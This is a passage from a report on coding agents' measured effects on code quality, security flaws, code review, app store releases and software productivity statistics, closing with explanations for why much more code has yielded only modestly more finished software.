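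Teams that write rules for agents may also be more careful in general, and some may have written the rules only after agents arrived. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues therefore present the result as a hypothesis for others to test. A team can try it with little effort, since the files are often only a few pages long. In a separate sample of company repositories, developers never changed 74% of such files after the first commit.

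Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) found much less damage in a study of program structure, *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, which compared 74 Java projects that adopted agents with 77 that did not. They counted architectural smells, which are structural problems such as circular dependencies between parts of a program. The adopters' code grew by 12.8%, but the number of smells rose by only 1.1%, a rise that could be due to chance.

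Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but Larsen and Moghaddam point out that this was because the code grew while the problems stayed. The ratio alone could therefore mislead a team into thinking that agents had improved its design. Agents added code without visibly harming the structure of these projects, though the data cover only six months after adoption and structural problems build up slowly.

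### Security flaws and failures in use

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran analysis programs on the code before and after each of 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 repositories. The programs found at least one new problem in 9.1% of the commits. Of the problems, 89% were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without breaking it.

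The AI tools' commits removed 439,817 code smells and added 432,748, a small net improvement. However, they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they could track were still in the latest version of the code. The share was almost the same for problems more than nine months old as for those under three months old, which suggests that developers either fix these problems early or leave them alone.

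The 9.1% doesn't show whether agents are worse than people, because there are no human commits to compare it with. The analysis programs also raise false alarms, which made up about one in seven of the warnings that Liu and colleagues checked by hand.

Xia and Miller found that, per line of source code, agents' commits introduced 14% more security warnings than human commits and 51% more of the most severe kind. Per line in the files that list a program's outside libraries, agents' commits introduced 10% more known vulnerabilities. These are among the most precise estimates in the study. A warning marks a risky pattern, which an attacker may or may not be able to exploit. A scanner might also miss a flaw if each line of the code looks normal, such as a cancellation link that lets a stranger read a patient's records.

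Some mistakes by agents reached working projects. In Firecrawl, Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable, so the function failed whenever someone ran it, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. Copilot made a similar error in Intel's librealsense that lasted over three weeks. In a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote code that built a database query from user input, which could have let an attacker insert commands. The code remained there for several weeks. Human programmers make these mistakes too.

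None of these studies counts outages, which matter more to users than warnings do. Tracing an outage to an agent is hard because several people and agents may have edited the faulty lines by the time something fails. DORA's survey linked heavier AI use to more failed changes, and CircleCI recorded more failed runs on main branches, but neither traced those failures to specific agent-written code.

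### Who checks the code

Projects that merge more pull requests without review have more trouble with agents' code. Xia and Miller found that for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests a project merged unreviewed, its agents' lines changed about 6% more often relative to human lines. The result is barely statistically significant, and projects that skip review may be careless in other ways. If the link is causal, the 31% rise in unreviewed merges that Faros reported is a concern.

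In one study, developers showed little sign of becoming less careful after agents arrived. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 AIDev repositories before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agents. Developers in the repositories with agents wrote 76.8% longer pull-request descriptions, their testing improved a little on all three measures, and their coding effort stayed the same. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but this also happened in the comparison group, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends rather than agents.

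This result is favourable, but with reservations. An agent can write a long description in seconds, so length is weak evidence of care. The developers in the comparison group may also have used AI without leaving a trace, in which case AI could have caused part of the wider trend and the comparison would not show it.

Awan found faster reviews, while Chen and Stratton found that code review took longer at firms after they adopted agents. Both can be right, because a request can wait three days in a queue before a reviewer spends five minutes on it, and paid staff at a company may apply stricter rules than open-source volunteers.

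Projects can hand some of the checking to AI to save developers time. Developers at Google spend about an hour on average steering a change through review, according to earlier research cited in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026). That study collected 54,713 review comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex from 341 Python repositories, or about 160 per repository. These projects use AI reviewers heavily, but the number of comments doesn't show that they help. Bots also review agents' pull requests more often than they review people's, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change*.

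*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* examined 465 agent-written pull requests and found that reviewing and fixing them took more tokens when the code had a poor CodeHealth score, a measure of how easily people can maintain it. On such code, the review agents took more turns and read more of the surrounding code, but raised no more comments. The study doesn't establish that poor code health caused the extra token use, but a team that plans to leave technical debt for agents to fix should probably expect higher token costs.

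Some of the debt is outside the code. The same study cites Storey (2026), who distinguishes technical debt from cognitive debt (gaps in a team's shared understanding of its program) and intent debt (unrecorded reasons behind the code). If the booking company's agent deletes the odd rounding of appointments to the quarter hour, an AI reviewer can't detect that one hospital depends on it when nobody wrote that down.

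## New software on the market and in economic statistics

If coding agents lead to more finished software, the extra programs should appear outside the companies that write them, first in app stores and libraries of code, and eventually in national statistics. Mike Judge, a software developer and early user of AI tools, proposed this test in September 2025 in *Where's the Shovelware?*, which asked why there was no flood of new programs if so many developers had become so fast. Shovelware is software that people turn out cheaply and in bulk. Judge expected to see, among other things, "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", the largest online store for computer games.

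### The missing flood

Judge had recently told someone that AI made him about 25% faster. After reading about METR's first trial, in which developers felt faster but worked more slowly, he began timing his own work with and without AI. AI seemed to slow him down by a median of 21%, but the difference could have been due to chance, and he would have needed another four months of data to find out. He could rule out a doubling of his speed, because an effect that large would already have been obvious.

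He then collected charts of new software releases around the world, which were flat at best and showed no jump after 2022 or 2023. He concluded that nobody was shipping more than before. OSnews' *Vibecoding* went further and took his post to mean that the tools made no one more productive. Flat totals can't establish that, since some developers may have sped up while others slowed down, and many write software that is never sold to the public.

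Searls (2025) published the best reply, *I've got your shovelware right here*, within days. He pointed out that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just as coding tools became useful. Claude Code, for example, was available only as a limited preview until May. Searls also thought that few developers had really adopted agents by then, and mentioned a team with unlimited access to Anthropic's models, which none of its developers had used in August.

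Searls also argued that a single project finished faster than anyone could have done it by hand would prove the tools useful. The week before, he had spent about three hours at the computer building a small program that would otherwise have taken him weeks. His example counters the claim that AI speeds up nobody, but Judge had asked how common such gains were. Searls also admitted that he would never have bothered to write the program by hand, which makes it one of METR's Cadillac tasks.

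Santo found Judge's question compelling in September 2025, but returned to it in February 2026 with *The shovelware cometh* (Santo, 2026), whose title announced a flood of new software.

### Python packages

Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026), two researchers at the AI company Answer.AI, were less sure. In *So where are all the AI apps?*, published in March, they counted packages on PyPI, the public library of ready-made Python components. PyPI held about 800,000 packages, and its growth showed no visible change in trend after ChatGPT appeared. The monthly count of new packages spiked a few times, but the spikes came from spam and malware.

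Anyone can upload an empty package, so Gallagher and Dimmendaal also counted how often developers released new versions of the 1,500 most downloaded packages. The median rose from five releases a year to six in 2022 and was back at five in 2025.

Packages first released after ChatGPT had a median of 35 releases in 2023, seven times the median for the oldest group. Young packages have always been updated more often than old ones, but the gap used to be modest. Gallagher and Dimmendaal then used GPT-5.2 to sort the packages by whether they were about AI. New packages about AI had a median of around 55 releases in 2023, while other new packages had release counts much closer to those of new packages in earlier years.

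The two researchers suggest that people who build AI tools may be better at using them, or that investors' money has paid for more developers and longer hours on AI projects. They doubt that skill explains most of the rise, because their own gains from AI are far smaller. The dates support their doubt, at least for agents. The rate peaked in 2023, more than a year before interactive agents became common, so agents can't have caused the peak.

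PyPI data are a fairly crude measure of agents' effects, however. The list of 1,500 packages reflects downloads in December 2025, so any package from 2023 on it must have become popular quickly, which usually means it has a busy team. Older packages on the list may be finished and need few updates. The data also end about a month after Claude Opus 4.5 was released. Gallagher and Dimmendaal can confidently reject claims that developers in general are 10 or 100 times as productive, but smaller gains would be harder to see. Demirer and colleagues estimated that individual developers who adopted interactive agents made 20% more releases, and a gain of that size would only raise the median from five releases a year to six.

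### New apps since 2025

Demirer and colleagues counted all merged pull requests and new repositories on public GitHub. Both grew steadily from 2019 to 2024, then rose well above that trend from early 2025, pull requests more so than repositories. By early 2026, Claude Code had written or signed over 5% of public commits. The true share must be higher, because developers often commit an agent's work under their own names.

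Demirer and colleagues then examined four places where people get finished software: Apple's App Store, Google Play for Android phones, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. They used repeated snapshots of each catalogue because a single snapshot would miss apps that had already disappeared. They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung because these often come preinstalled on new devices.

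| Store | New titles per month, earlier | New titles per month, spring 2026 | Share of new titles with a tiny audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 | 79%, rising to 86% (fewer than 10 ratings) |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 | Up slightly (fewer than 100 downloads) |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 | 18%, rising to 31% (fewer than 10 downloads) |
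| SourceForge | No acceleration | No acceleration | Not measured |

The growth in new apps best fits the timing of agents in Apple's App Store, where the number rose sharply during 2025 and faster still in 2026. Growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before agents. Extensions are simple programs, so autocomplete may have been enough to help. New releases on Google Play had been falling since mid-2020, when they exceeded 120,000 a month, but the decline stopped and partly reversed in 2025. Google also removes many more apps than the other stores, which makes its numbers harder to interpret.

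The rise at Apple continued in later counts. The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower counted 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier, according to Tilley (2026). It counted about 560,000 in the first half of the year, twice as many as a year before, according to a New York Times article that The Star in Malaysia ran as *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026). That leaves about 324,000 for the second quarter, or 108,000 a month, close to what Demirer and colleagues found for April.

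These figures are estimates because, according to MacStories' *App Store Chaos*, Sensor Tower has no direct access to Apple's sales data and extrapolates from what it collects. Even accounts that rely on the firm differ a little. Tilley and the Times give 30% growth in new apps for 2025, while The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* gives 24% for the year and 60% for December alone, citing the investment firm a16z. The counts of new apps are probably more reliable than the download estimates, since anyone can see when an app enters the store.

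The trend on Android is less clear. The tracking firm Appfigures, cited by Digital Today, found that app launches on the two big stores together rose 104% in the year to April 2026, while launches on Apple's store rose 89%. This implies that launches on Google Play more than doubled, which does not look like the modest recovery that Demirer and colleagues describe. The two counts may differ in how they treat apps that Google later removes.

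Judge's flood of new apps has therefore arrived, at least at Apple, about a year after his data ended. But the number of new apps is a poor measure of how fast developers work. On the App Store, it fell from a record of about 890,000 in 2016 to about 420,000 in 2022, as users settled on a handful of apps and developers had less reason to make more. On Google Play, it fell by about two thirds over a period in which both Copilot and ChatGPT were released. Since these counts can fall so far while tools improve, enthusiasm may also explain much of a rise.

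#### Newcomers and professionals

The growth also seems to come largely from newcomers. Naavik's *Is the era of mobile AI slop games here?* counts mobile game publishers as returning if they had released another game in the previous 12 months, and as new if they had not. Between March 2025 and February 2026, the number of new publishers on iOS grew by 21%, while the number of returning ones fell by 7%. On Android, new publishers grew by 82% and returning ones by 17%.

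Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago whom the Times interviewed, is one of the newcomers. He had never made a mobile app before last winter, when he used AI tools to build a news reader in seven weeks, including the preparation for Apple's store. His second app, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week. Agents helped him make something he probably would not have made otherwise. This is a real gain, but a different one from an established studio finishing its next game in half the time. Naavik's figures contain little sign of that kind of gain in Apple's store, though they would miss studios that used the saved time to update existing games.

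Steam, where Judge had looked for Tetris clones, gives the least support to the claim that agents have increased software output. TechSpot reports that 19,112 games appeared there in 2025. *Is building games faster really better?* (2026), a post on a forum for game developers, calculates yearly growth from the same public database. The number of new games released each year grew by about 1,000 to 1,800 a year between 2019 and 2023, by 4,487 in 2024 and by 2,921 in 2025. The largest increase came before agents were in wide use, and growth slowed in the first year that they were. According to the post, the recent increase seems to consist mostly of games that Steam's owner, Valve, labels "limited" because they have not yet attracted many buyers.

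### Whether people use the new apps

Demirer and colleagues also measured how much people used the new apps. They grouped the apps by the month they first appeared and added up each group's use over the apps' first three months. They counted downloads on Android and Chrome, and ratings for Apple apps because Apple doesn't publish downloads.

Total use did not rise in any of these stores. In Apple's store and Google Play, it was about the same for apps released in 2025 as for those released in 2024, although Apple had far more new apps in 2025. In the Chrome store, it fell quickly, but it was already falling before agents were introduced.

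Demirer and colleagues consider three ways in which the new apps could still have benefited users, and reject all of them. Total use would have gone up if agents had produced big hits, or if thousands of niche apps had each found a small group of users, as seems to have happened with books written with AI on Amazon. People could also have switched to apps that suited them better without using apps more overall. The researchers answer that such apps would then reach at least a small audience, whereas a growing share of new apps reaches almost nobody.

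The last argument is weaker than presented, because the share of apps that find an audience can fall while their number rises. Sensor Tower's figures imply about 43,000 new Apple apps a month in early 2025 and 79,000 a month a year later. If 21% of the first group and 14% of the second got ten ratings, the number that did so rose by roughly a fifth, from about 9,000 a month to 11,000. This calculation is approximate and mixes two sources, but people may have wanted some of the new apps. Most of the additional apps still didn't find an audience.

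Usage totals are also not very sensitive to small successes. If one hit app collects 500,000 ratings in its first three months, it counts as much as 25,000 apps with 20 ratings each, so the total for a month without such a hit could hide a considerable improvement among small apps.

Total App Store downloads, which include those of old apps, barely grew either. The Times cites Sensor Tower's estimate of 17.6 billion in the first half of 2026, up 2%. Pérez's two apps together had 21,300 downloads, or about one in every 800,000. If each of the roughly 280,000 additional apps had matched the 1,300 downloads of his first, they would have added only about 2% to the total.

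### What ratings and downloads miss

Ratings are a poor measure of how many people use an app, because most users never rate anything. An app with several hundred regular users can easily have fewer than ten ratings. Downloads overstate use because they include everyone who opened an app once and forgot it. Neither measure captures how much an app is worth to its users, a limitation that Demirer and colleagues also note, particularly for free apps. They also had barely a year of data on apps from the agent era, and some apps take longer than that to attract users.

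Some of the new software never reaches a store. In *The shovelware cometh*, a reply to Santo's post, the developer Walker expects that many people are now building things for themselves and showing them to a friend at most. Searls' three-hour program fits that description. If a parent has an agent write a shopping-list app that the whole family uses daily, the app will have either no downloads or only four, and with four it would count as a failure.

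More important for large projects, a count of new apps leaves out improvements to old ones. These counts would miss a faster Linux kernel, and they would miss the booking company's cancellation button, which is part of a program that has been on sale for years. Demirer and colleagues say their marketplaces don't cover software for businesses or for a firm's internal use, where a large part of professional development takes place. App counts are best at detecting small new programs by individuals, which is the kind of work where agents are likely to do best.

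People are spending more on apps other than games, though they aren't downloading them more often. According to Sensor Tower data reported by Dubach in *Where mobile money goes now*, purchases inside these apps rose 21% to $85.6 billion in 2025, while spending in games hardly changed. The growth comes largely from subscriptions, including those to AI services, and a ChatGPT subscription is not evidence that agents helped anyone write better apps. Spending figures also omit apps that earn money from advertisements. The mobile advertising analyst Eric Seufert told the Times that many apps built with AI may do so, because in-app purchases are more complicated to set up.

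Apple's *App Store ecosystem reaches record $1.4 trillion* (2026) reports the largest spending figure, from a study by economists at Analysis Group of everything people bought through apps in 2025. That figure is the least useful here because most of it is ordinary shopping, such as groceries and travel, done on a phone. Billings grew four times as much in apps with AI features for consumers, according to the announcement, but developers could have written those apps by hand.

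### Software firms in the official figures

Government statisticians measure productivity as output per hour of work. For most industries, output means sales adjusted for price changes, so it doesn't depend on how many programs a firm releases or how many lines of code they contain. This measure is closer to what economists care about than a count of new apps, but it takes much longer to publish.

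Productivity at U.S. software publishers rose 12.9% in 2025, the largest increase among the 30 service industries covered in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (August 2026). Output rose 12.1% and hours worked fell 0.7%. *Labor Productivity for Information*, in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, provides yearly figures for comparison.

| Year | Productivity growth, US software publishers |
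|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.7% |
| 2022 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 6.9% |
| 2024 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 12.9% |

Of the official statistics, software publishers' productivity best fits the claims about agents, since it covers the right industry and jumps in the right year. But the jump isn't unprecedented. The industry's productivity has grown by an average of 9.7% a year since 1987, so one could equally describe 2025 as a return to normal after some weak years.

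Output grew only slightly faster than its average of 10.6% a year since 2019. Hours worked changed more, falling after growing by about 6% a year. Firms may have needed fewer additional people because agents did some of the work, but they may also have been recovering from earlier overhiring or handing work to contractors, whose hours do not count in the industry that hires them. The bureau lists contract services among the many influences on its productivity figures.

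Sales are also an imperfect measure of what developers produce. If the booking company uses its agent to give existing clinics a better program at the same price, its sales stay the same, and statisticians will record an improvement only if their price index accounts for the higher quality. Conversely, a software firm can raise its sales with a popular AI product without its own developers getting any faster.

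*Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, reports that output per worker in the information sector grew 13.7% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers, and its growth has averaged 7.7% since 2010. The post concludes that it "seems possible" that these are early gains from AI.

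Software developers are only some of the information sector's workers, and data centers can sell much more computing power with few additional staff when their owners buy more machines. Productivity in broadcasting and telecommunications also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to software development; at wired telephone companies, it fell 10.8% in 2025. These factors affect the figure for software publishers less, but that figure ends in December 2025, only five weeks after Opus 4.5 came out.

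### The economy as a whole

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Companies had been buying computers for years while national productivity grew slowly. Productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, and many economists gave computers much of the credit. Solow's remark was accurate when he made it, but it didn't mean that computers were useless. Demirer and colleagues cite the remark because the same question has come up with AI.

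On December 8, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest rate since 2020. The rise within the quarter was about 1.2%, which would come to 4.9% if it continued for a year. Productivity was 2.4% higher than in the same quarter of 2025.

Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but about the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, two years before developers had interactive agents. Agents therefore did not start it, although they may be contributing to it now.

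The newest figures are also the least reliable. In November, the bureau first estimated third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6%, and growth over the year at 2.1%. Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), the March 5 release, revised productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 to 5.2%. If the latest figure of 4.9% is the highest rate since 2020, the bureau must have lowered the 2025 figure since March.

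The usual way to estimate an activity's effect on national productivity is to multiply its share of the economy by its gain in productivity. If the work of software developers accounts for 1.5% of American output, which is a rough guess, and agents made all developers 20% more productive in a year, national productivity would rise by 0.3%. The yearly figure was revised by the same amount between November and December, so a gain of this size would not be visible in the national figures.

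A doubling within one year would add 1.5 percentage points to growth, more than the difference between the latest 2.4% and the 1.5% average of the previous business cycle. The rest of the economy would have had to do worse than before to hide it. A doubling over three years would add about half a point a year, which economists would find very hard to separate from other causes.

The information sector as a whole is easier to see in economic statistics. It has only 1.8% of employment, but the data behind the FRED Blog's chart imply that its workers each produce about four times the national average, so the sector makes up roughly 7% of the economy. Its output per worker grew 6 percentage points faster than usual in the year to mid-2026. That faster growth, whatever its cause, would account for about 0.4 points of the 2.2% growth in the whole economy.

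For much software, statisticians can't tell when developers produce more, though even these calculations assume they can. A bank doesn't sell the programs it writes for itself, so they have no market price, and the national accounts value them mainly at what they cost to make. If the bank's developers finish twice as much for the same pay, recorded investment in software stays the same. The gain enters the statistics only when the bank serves more customers or needs fewer hours to serve them, and it is then hard to trace to the code.

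## Why more code has brought a smaller rise in finished software

Developers on GitHub who adopted interactive agents changed more than eight times as many lines of code but published only a fifth more releases. Companies that bought agents merged more code without clearly finishing more work, and a large increase in new apps brought no rise in total use. There are at least six explanations for this gap, and several can be true at once. Which of them are correct determines whether better models will close the gap.

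### The part of the week that agents speed up

Developers do a lot besides writing code. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), participants estimated that writing code took 29% of a regular week, meetings 17%, debugging 14% and running tests 10%. Suppose coding is 30% of the work behind a finished feature, and an agent makes it s times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The feature then needs 0.7 + 0.3/s of its old time, so the team's output grows by this factor:

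output gain = 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ s)

If coding takes 30% of the time on a project and the other work takes as long as before, coding twice as fast gives 1.18 times the output, and coding ten times as fast gives 1.37 times. Even infinitely fast coding would give only 1.43 times. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer that must do part of its work in sequence.

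The ceiling depends on what counts as coding. In *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of Microsoft developers, coding took about 11% of the week, which would cap the gain at 1.12 times. Atlassian, the company behind Jira, gives 16% in *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists*, and *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) gives 25% to 35% for writing and testing code together. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a survey in which coding takes over 60% of developers' time once it includes debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). That would raise the ceiling to at least 2.5 times. The broad definitions are a better guide to agents than the narrow ones, which suit autocomplete, because agents also debug and run tests.

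The calculation also leaves out new work that the tools create. In METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues saw developers replace some of their coding and searching with prompting, waiting and checking the AI's output. If an agent halves coding time but adds work equal to 5% of the original total time, the speedup falls from 1.18 times to 1.11 times.

Chen and Stratton rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished issues at the average firm that adopted agents. An agent that doubles coding speed would raise the firm's output by about 9% if half the engineers used it, which is within that limit, but would exceed the limit if all of them did. Because coding takes up only part of engineers' time, developers could honestly report large savings while their firms saw little change, even if quality did not fall and there was no shortage of customers.

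### How a gain shrinks on the way to a release

Demirer and colleagues turn the same idea into a model of the whole production chain. Each step combines what arrives from the step below with human effort, as when a developer checks some files and bundles them into a commit. If the amount arriving from below rises and the human effort stays the same, output at the next step rises by the factor G:

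G = [θA^ρ + 1 − θ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

A is the factor by which the lower step's output rose. θ (theta), between 0 and 1, measures how much a step depends on material from the step below. If θ is 0.75, a 1% rise in that material raises the step's output by about 0.75%. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between incoming material and human effort. When σ is above 1, plentiful code can make up for scarce review, and unlimited code brings unlimited software. When it is below 1, code and review are each of little use without the other. ρ (rho) is σ rewritten to suit the equation.

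Demirer and colleagues estimated θ and σ from the 2022 data on autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines. They started from the 3.28-fold rise in lines and looked for the two values that best reproduced the rises at the five later steps. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. For files, the predicted multiple is (0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.54, a rise of 54%. That 1.54 then becomes A for commits, and each later step is calculated the same way.

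| Step | Autocomplete, model | Autocomplete, observed | Interactive agents, model | Interactive agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +54% | +51% | +58% | +187% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% | +32% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% | +20% | +65% |
| Projects | +13% | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% | +9% | +20% |

The good match for autocomplete is a weak test, because the researchers chose the two values to fit those five numbers. If the supply of code becomes unlimited, the term with A disappears, files rise by at most 59%, and releases rise by only about 9%. By this calculation, autocomplete had already brought nearly all the extra releases that more lines alone could bring.

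The model behind the 9% figure holds human effort at every later step fixed, so a developer who saves two hours on code can't spend them on review. Demirer and colleagues call this a significant simplification. The time-share calculation assumes saved hours can move freely, which is one reason its ceiling is much higher. The 9% figure is also very sensitive to σ. With the same θ, unlimited code would raise releases by 31% if σ were 0.5 and by 125% if it were 0.75.

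Gains from agents exceed the model's predictions because the predictions in the table assume that agents only write lines of code, when they also do part of the work at later steps. A gain at a later step passes through fewer human steps, so more of it reaches releases. In the model, doubling the lines of code raises releases by 8%, while doubling pull requests raises them by 25%. With autonomous agents, commits rose by 34%, close to the 32% the model predicts for a tool that only writes lines, but pull requests rose by 72%, compared with a predicted 20%.

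A fairer test starts from the rise in pull requests that interactive agents brought and applies the formula only to the last two steps, where these tools do nothing. The formula then predicts 21% more releases, and the observed rise was 20%. This agreement is impressive because the values of θ and σ came from a different tool three years earlier. The formula also fits Claude Code adopters considered separately, who published 29% more releases against a predicted 28%. Codex adopters opened 62% more pull requests, for which the formula predicts about 21% more releases, but their releases did not rise at all. Either the last steps work differently for those developers, or many of the extra pull requests contained little that anyone wanted to release.

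#### A company that widened the bottleneck

If people at one step can't keep up, work should pile up in front of them. Reviews did slow down at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. A newer study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail on how this happens. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools.

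The company reached the goal in April 2026, the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests that month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Because the workforce had also grown, the company's total tripled. The number of people reviewing code grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

The company mostly solved this by having AI review code. By the end, AI tools reviewed 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a person wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%, so many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written still took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than others by the same author in the same month.

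The share of pull requests that developers later reverted did not rise, and the merge rate did not fall much. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures would miss outages and code that becomes harder to change. The case supports the bottleneck explanation and shows that a company can widen a bottleneck quickly if it accepts less human checking. It doesn't show that finished software doubled, because the researchers had no issue-tracking data and could not tell what the extra pull requests achieved.

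### Goals that a computer can check

An agent can make hundreds of attempts without asking anyone if it can run a test that shows within seconds whether each one failed. When only a person can judge the result, that person has to spend time on every attempt. This helps explain why agents could build a C compiler, with an existing compiler to compare against, but struggle with a small change to a program whose maintainers care about things no test covers.

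Unlike the bottleneck model, which divides software work by step, this explanation predicts different gains on different projects at the same step. He and colleagues found that after developers at the company adopted AI, their pull requests rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. The older code includes the product's core, which developers began in 2012. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down, also used old, large projects that they knew well.

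However, a repository's age is an imperfect measure of how easily its code can be checked. The newer repositories also use more modern programming languages and tools, which may suit AI better, and an old project can have thousands of good tests. But old projects do tend to accumulate requirements that nobody wrote down, such as the booking company's quarter-hour rounding. Demirer made a related point to MIT Sloan, saying that AI can resolve a step in the process as long as that step isn't defined by technical or institutional knowledge.

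Agents' habits may add to the difficulty. According to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), agents tend to produce more code, because writing it takes them little effort, and to make local fixes, because redesigning a whole program uses many tokens. A local patch and a better design pass the same tests if both give the right answer. Whoever reviews or later changes the code then has more work, which is consistent with METR's finding that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

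Checkable goals therefore partly explain where the bottlenecks are. Code is easy to produce in bulk because computers can run it, while a person usually has to decide whether a release is ready. But people can make more of the work checkable by computer. When building the C compiler, Carlini spent much of his effort on tests and feedback for the agents, and an ordinary company can do the same for its own product. The booking company could write a test for the rounding in ten minutes if somebody remembered why the rounding was there.

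### Users have limited time

Customers don't have twice as much time to try apps when a store lists twice as many. If demand limits software, releases should rise while use stays flat and the average new app gets fewer users. This is close to what happened in Apple's store, where launches doubled and downloads rose by about 2%.

Demirer and colleagues give two possible explanations for the flat usage and say their data can't distinguish between them. The new apps may be worse, because their makers sped up the coding but not the testing and polishing. Or the apps may be as good as before, but search rankings and recommendations can show people only so many of them.

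The large number of unused apps may have a less discouraging explanation. When an app takes a week instead of six months to build, people publish ideas they would previously have dropped. Good apps may still appear and find users, alongside many others whose makers never expected much. In that case, average use per app falls because the mix of apps has changed, even if no developer is doing worse work than before.

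Limited demand can't explain the earlier part of the gap. Chen and Stratton found that code reviews became slower and reviewers asked for more revisions, and a shortage of users causes neither. Weak demand would more plausibly lead a company's managers to start fewer projects and cut staff, but the data contain no clear sign of job cuts. Limited demand is still a good explanation of the final step in consumer apps and a reason to expect little extra revenue from features like the booking company's eighth.

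### Benefits that the counts leave out

Some of what agents produce never appears in an app store or a release. The marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied omit business and internal software, and no study counts the scripts that agents write for analysts to use once and delete. Developers may also use the time they save to improve their existing work. Developers in Atlassian's 2025 survey said they spent it improving code, developing new features and writing documentation. Of these, only the new features would be likely to show up as additional software.

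Small time savings are also hard to detect. *Knowledge Activation* cites a 2025 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, in which nearly nine in ten developers reported saving at least an hour a week and one in five reported saving eight hours or more. One hour is 2.5% of a 40-hour week, far too little to detect in any of the release counts, but eight hours is a fifth of the week and ought to be visible in some of the data.

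Developers do not seem to be taking the gain as shorter hours, at least at the company with the doubling target. They were active on about one more day a month than before, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The target itself may have caused this, so it is weak evidence about workplaces where people can leave early unnoticed. It is also uncertain whether the gain went into better quality. Code became more complex in projects that adopted Cursor, and in one study agents' lines later needed more bug fixes than human lines, though neither result held up under every method.

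Public code that its owner never packages as a numbered release, such as a website that updates continuously, could help explain the gap between commits and releases on GitHub. Private scripts can't explain it, because the extra commits are public.

Chen and Stratton's data should include much of the internal work, since companies use Jira for their own tools as well as for products. But an issue that a developer completes more thoroughly still counts as one issue, so the study could miss a sizeable improvement in quality. Uncounted internal work and quality improvements probably account for part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much, and the same explanation could easily be given for any gain that fails to appear.

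### Firms that have not yet changed how they work

Computers took a long time to raise productivity. Research on the 1970s to the 1990s found that large investments in computers raised it only in firms that also changed their routines, trained their staff and let more people make decisions. Coding agents may need similar changes. Suppose a developer has an agent write code, then tests, then documentation, and reads each before moving on to the next. The agent does most of the work, but the developer has to stop and check three times. If the agent does all three jobs and runs the tests before anyone looks, the developer checks once. This saves time only if colleagues agree on the new routine and trust the tests.

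If this is why the gains are small, they should grow over time even when the tools stay the same. At the company He and colleagues studied, announcing the target had almost no effect. Pull requests per developer rose by about 12% when developers began using AI and kept rising as they used it more, reaching 1.46 times the earlier level by April 2026. By then, the company was spending $856 per developer a month on Claude Code, up from $42 the previous July. Managers, many of whom had shipped little code before, increased their output more than any other group.

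It is unclear how much developers' gains grow with practice. Developers who complete more work also accumulate more AI-written code, so heavy use could be a result of high output. When He and colleagues followed developers by the number of months since they began, the average gain was 1.32 times at three months, 1.27 at six and 1.41 at nine, so it did not rise steadily. The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, while the lightest users gained nothing.

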